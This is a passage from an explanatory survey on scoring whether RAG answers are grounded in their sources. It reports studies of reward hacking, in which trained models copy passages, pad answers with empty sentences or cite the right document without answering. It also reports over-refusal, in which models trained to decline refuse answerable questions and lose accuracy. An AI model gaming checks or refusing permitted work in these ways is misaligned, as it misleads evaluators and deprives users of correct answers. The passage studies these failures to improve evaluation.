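| The claims combine validly | Arithmetic, units and any rules that someone has written down | Whether two values belong together when no written rule covers them |
| Nothing needed is missing | Whether the answer contains every item on a list of required facts | What belongs on the list |

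An evaluator should report each of these checks separately rather than average them into one score, because a failure on any premise can make the answer wrong. With a valid manual, Answer A could pass the checks on the source's truth and on how the answer combines its claims. An average would then give it a fair amount of credit even though its torque is dangerous. The evaluator should also reject any answer that fails on something safety-critical.

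Some of the expert's work needs doing only once. An engineer can list the required safety steps for each procedure, or record which bulletin replaces which page, and software can then check thousands of answers against these records. Unusual cases, such as a pump with replacement parts from another manufacturer, will still need individual judgment.

Experts who rely on the same documents can also repeat the mistakes in them. If the manufacturer calculated 52 Nm incorrectly, the bulletin, the model's answer and an engineer's review may all contain the same error. To find out whether 52 Nm seals a stainless housing, someone has to tighten the bolts to that torque, run the pump at full pressure and check for leaks, preferably on several pumps and again after many hours of operation.

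## Untraceable but correct answers, and the effect of optimising the ratio

An answer can also fail a support check and still be right, as when the search step misses the pump manual but the model recalls the correct value, 60 Nm. A company that blocks unsupported claims would lose this answer. Training a model to raise the ratio carries a different risk, because the model can raise it without getting better at reading manuals.

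### How a correct claim ends up without support

Correct answers are often untraceable because the model has used background knowledge. A BBC article about asylum seekers mentions "Mr Juncker", and the language model BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 BART summaries.

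| Detail in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the added details were true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of such additions were false in the older systems they studied, although they labeled whole stretches of text rather than single details. The share of unsupported claims that are true therefore varies too much between systems to calculate an error rate from the ratio alone.

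A correct answer may also be untraceable because it was calculated. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a hard question into smaller ones and saves the evidence for each. One question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. Rosalynn Carter was born on 18 August 1927 and the signing was on 17 September 1978, so the answer is 51, a number that appears on none of the three pages the system opened. On 824 questions of this type, 66.1% of the system's answers were correct and could be found as text in the saved evidence. When a program also reran the recorded calculations, the figure rose to 72.3%.

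Some claims follow only from two passages together. Suppose a parts list shows that a model has a stainless housing, and the manual specifies 60 Nm for stainless housings. A checker that reads one passage at a time will find no support for "tighten this model to 60 Nm". In the Canadian legal study, many of the claims the judge wrongly rejected combined passages like this.

Text extraction can also lose the evidence. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers, and reports that the text extracted from a PDF often lacks the equations. Across prompt revisions, the system answered one question about an equation correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again. The equation was missing from the text throughout, so the correct answers can't have come from reading it. Extraction could lose a scanned torque table in the same way.

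Finally, the citation may lead to the wrong page. A preprint and the published version of a paper often have different page numbers, so a claim taken from one may fail a check against the other. In Chauhan's tests, the page numbers of tables and figures matched the annotators' in 72% of cases when official copies were used and about 41% when preprints were used.

The model may also cite a page it never received. An early version of the system gave it four pages from each paper, plus a list of all the table and figure captions with their page numbers. In 45 cases, the four pages didn't include the one with the evidence. The model still cited a location in 31 of them and was right in seven, all for tables or figures whose page numbers it could have found in the caption list.

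### An audit of supported and unsupported answers

Chauhan then tested whether support predicts correctness. His system, which uses Claude Sonnet 5, had answered 55 questions with known answers, and some questions had more than one part. The same model audited each answer. It received the question, the answer and the extracted text of the cited pages, and had to reject anything the text did not state, even if it was true.

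| Answer format | Supported answers that were correct | Unsupported answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Free-form | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Withholding the unsupported multiple-choice answers would have cut accuracy sharply:

all answers given: (22 + 15) ÷ 41 = 0.902

unsupported answers withheld: 22 ÷ 41 = 0.537

Withholding the unsupported answers would have lost 15 correct answers and avoided one wrong one. The benchmark gives no credit for a blank, so withholding an answer could never raise this score. If it deducted *k* points for each wrong answer, giving all the answers would earn 37 − 4*k* and withholding the unsupported ones would earn 22 − 3*k*, so withholding would be better only if *k* were above 15.

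For the free-form answers, withholding would have removed five correct answers and seven wrong ones. This would raise the score if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 0.7 points. The format may explain part of the difference, since a model can often pick the right option by ruling out the others, without finding the page that proves it. The free-form scores are also less reliable, because the system wrote terse answers and each had to match a full reference sentence exactly.

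Chauhan concludes that support and correctness are close to independent on these questions, but the sample is too small to show that. If one more unsupported multiple-choice answer had been wrong, the two accuracy rates would have been 88% and 87.5%. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from supported answers being 24 points less accurate to 18 points more accurate on multiple-choice questions, and from 21 points less to 46 points more on free-form ones. The data are therefore compatible with support being a useful signal of correctness, a useless one or a slightly misleading one.

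The audit also can't show why the unsupported answers were right. The model may have learned the papers' results in training, or it may have read a table correctly from an image of the page. The system provides these images for cited tables, but the auditor didn't receive them. The auditor may also have missed some of the support, and the paper doesn't compare the auditor's verdicts with human ones.

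### When a correct answer is still not good enough

A mechanic given a torque figure of 60 Nm without a supporting source cannot tell whether that figure or 70 Nm is correct. The mechanic has to find the manual page before using either figure, so even a correct answer saves little time.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) argue that companies buy RAG systems expecting them to answer from the documents or decline. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three products they tested. They gave each product 1,000 short factual questions and a collection of 1,000 documents. For 18 questions, the collection turned out not to contain the answer, so the right response was to decline. Each product received every question three times, so it had 54 chances to answer without support.

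A correct answer normally scored 1 point, a wrong one −4 and a refusal 0. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The last column below applies this rule to the unsupported answers.

| Product | Unsupported answers given | Correct | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 12 | 6 | 6 | −18 |
| Gemini RAG | 53 | 33 | 20 | −47 |
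| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 9 | 6 | 3 | −6 |

Across all the questions, the products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered. Without support in the documents, they were right only 50% to 67% of the time. This is the opposite of the multiple-choice result in PageRecall, though it is based on just 18 questions.

Do Rosario and colleagues went further and took 4 points off for every unsupported answer, even correct ones. They reason that a model may know public facts from training but cannot recall anything about a company's private documents, so the habit of answering anyway is dangerous. That concern is fair, but the table shows that the ordinary penalty for wrong answers already made declining the better choice for all three products.

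Instead of blocking an answer, a system can keep it and report the auditor's verdict, as Chauhan's does. An internal help desk could do the same, with a warning that the cited page doesn't contain the claim. For a torque value or a drug dose, it's probably safer to withhold the answer and link to the most likely source page.

### Scoring that gives credit for declining

The traceable-fact ratio usually leaves refusals out, so it can't reward a model for declining at the right time. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, proposed a score that does:

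Trust-Score = (refusal score + answer score + citation score) ÷ 3

- **The refusal score** measures how well the model separates answerable from unanswerable questions. A question is answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer.
- **The answer score** measures how many of the expected claims the model states, counting only those that the documents contain.
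- **The citation score** combines citation precision and citation recall.

Trust-Score's answer score counts only the reference claims that the documents contain, which removes an advantage for models that rely on memory. Suppose a reference answer has four claims and the documents contain two of them. Under ordinary recall, a model that keeps to the documents can score at most 2/4, while one that adds the other two claims from memory can score 4/4. Under Trust-Score, both are marked on the two claims in the documents, so both can get full marks.

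Song and colleagues also built a training set, Trust-Align, with 19,000 pairs of better and worse responses. For an unanswerable question, the better response is a refusal. They compared models trained on these pairs with models trained by FRONT, an earlier method that improves citations but doesn't teach refusal. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Answerable | Answered, FRONT | Answered, Trust-Align | Trust-Score, FRONT | Trust-Score, Trust-Align |
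|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% | 56.7 | 69.2 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% | 18.9 | 55.0 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 99.5% | 16% | 27.2 | 44.9 |

Trust-Align trained the model to decline questions, but in all three datasets it answered fewer questions than could be answered from the documents. Refusing every question does not produce a high Trust-Score, however. Without this training, the same model declined every ELI5 question and scored 14.7.

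*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how this caution affects accuracy by testing two Trust-Align models on a benchmark that also accepts correct answers from parametric knowledge. Training had reduced accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which it had answered correctly before this training. Some of the drop is intended, since Trust-Align teaches models not to answer from memory.

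*ERA* (2026) takes a middle position. When the search fails but the answer is in the model's own knowledge, its training examples favour giving that answer. When the answer is in neither the model's knowledge nor the documents, the examples favour "I don't know" over even a correct guess. If the search missed the pump manual, Trust-Align would therefore teach a model to decline, while ERA would teach it to answer 60 Nm if it could reliably recall the value.

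Models still have trouble identifying which questions they should decline. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models correctly declined 81.9% of the time when the passages lacked the answer, and gave an ideal response 61.0% of the time when the passages contained it. They declined reliably when the passages were off topic, but less reliably when the passages were on topic and lacked the answer.

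Credit for refusals can also distort a score. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, found that a scorer modelled on a benchmark's official one could give credit for a refusal even when the question had an answer. The paper proposes an alternative that gives such refusals zero.

### What happens when the ratio becomes a target

A developer can raise the pump example's score without correcting the torque. Under the strict rules, Answer A scores 3/5. Removing the unit conversion and the threadlocker leaves three claims, all traceable as worded, so the score becomes 3/3 although the answer still gives the incorrect torque of 85 Nm. Adding five trivial facts from the manual to the original answer would raise its score to 8/10.

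Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models learn such shortcuts in training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding it according to the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting away from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

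| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

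Every version raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers less accurate. With the reward alone, the model mostly copied short pieces of the passages. Adding a penalty for copying stopped that, but the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

Copying works because a copied sentence almost always has support. In one set of answers labeled by people, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. With those rates, the ratio depends on how much the model copies:

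share supported = 87.8% + 10.3% × share of sentences copied

A model that goes from copying nothing to copying everything gains about 10 points, even if its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

Copying can be useful. Someone who needs a torque value may prefer the manual's exact words, which is why Bloomberg's EvidenT keeps its answers close to the source.

Citations allow a similar shortcut. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a question whose answer is "Rob Davies". The model found and cited the right document, then wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry without giving the name.

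Pham and colleagues propose a stricter reward that credits a sentence only if the model wrote it in its own words and the passages support it but the question alone doesn't. Training compares each sentence with all the others written for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically cut the error rate of sentences in the models' own words by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. In a human evaluation, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

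Exact-match scores on ASQA stayed within one point of the original models', so the answers became better supported without becoming more accurate. The trained models also declined to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. They used it to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on questions from real chat users.

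1. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each question.
2. The model answers the question without seeing the pages.
3. A search step picks the eight pieces of those pages most relevant to the answer.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

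When the reward is the share of correct claims, a model can raise it by padding its answer. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%, and adding ten trivial true claims raises the score to 95%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both versions score 0, and the model can only improve the score by correcting or removing the false claim. Checking the whole answer at once also avoids errors in splitting it into claims, and it made training two to four times faster.

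The reward is 1 whenever nothing in the retrieved text contradicts the answer, even if nothing supports it. An answer of 60 Nm that the model recalled from memory would earn 1 even if no page mentioned it, and so would "I don't know". The reward therefore encourages avoiding detectable errors, and a model could score well while its traceable-fact ratio stayed low.

The table compares this method with a reward based on VeriScore, which increases with the share of supported claims. All figures are for Qwen3-8B.

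| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Incorrect claims on other topics | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA (general facts) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA (difficult science) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
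| Average of ten tests of skills and knowledge | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The ten tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The VeriScore reward also reduced errors, but the model's open-ended answers became much worse, with more vague statements that were hard to fault. The team stopped training whenever any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%, so that rule partly explains the stable average.

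The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the improvement came from leaving out false statements. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, the model gave overly short and uninformative answers, which shows that even this reward can be exploited.

The model also learned to decline. The shares below are calculated from the paper's figures.

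| Test | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the trained model gave up about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided, whereas blocking PageRecall's unsupported multiple-choice answers would have given up 15 correct answers to avoid one wrong one. The results differ because the trained model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, while the audit selected answers by their citations. But Chen and colleagues' models answered from memory, so their results don't show how the reward would affect a system that answers from manuals.

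### Regrading only the supported claims

Evaluators can also change the measure so that shortcuts no longer raise the score. Turali and colleagues remove the unsupported claims from each answer and then grade what remains for correctness.

1. One model splits the answer into claims.
2. A second model, which doesn't see the reference answer, checks each claim against the evidence that the system saved.
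3. The accepted claims form a new answer.
4. The first model grades the new answer by the benchmark's usual rules. An empty answer scores zero.

The comparison is between PANINI-DR and two other research systems, all built on the same language model. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus and FRAMES, and F1 on MoNaCo, whose questions often have lists as answers.

| System | BrowseComp-Plus, original | BrowseComp-Plus, rebuilt | FRAMES, original | FRAMES, rebuilt | MoNaCo, original | MoNaCo, rebuilt |
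|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyMem | 48.7 | 48.0 | 70.8 | 43.6 | 0.612 | 0.352 |
| SLEUTH | 57.3 | 55.3 | 77.2 | 67.1 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
| PANINI-DR | 73.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 0.549 | 0.443 |

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus hardly changed, but HyMem lost 27 points on FRAMES and fell from first to last on MoNaCo. It had answered 154 of the 824 FRAMES questions without searching, so it had no retrieved evidence for those answers, though many of them may well have been right. PANINI-DR's developers designed this audit, and the systems save their evidence in different forms, so part of the gap may reflect differences in record-keeping.

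Under this measure, an answer that copies, pads or refuses gets no credit unless its remaining text answers the question. If the claims are taken as worded, Answer A would keep its bolt size, 85 Nm and re-check, and the grader would mark it wrong. Answer B would keep 60 Nm and be marked right. The result still depends on whether the reference answer is up to date.
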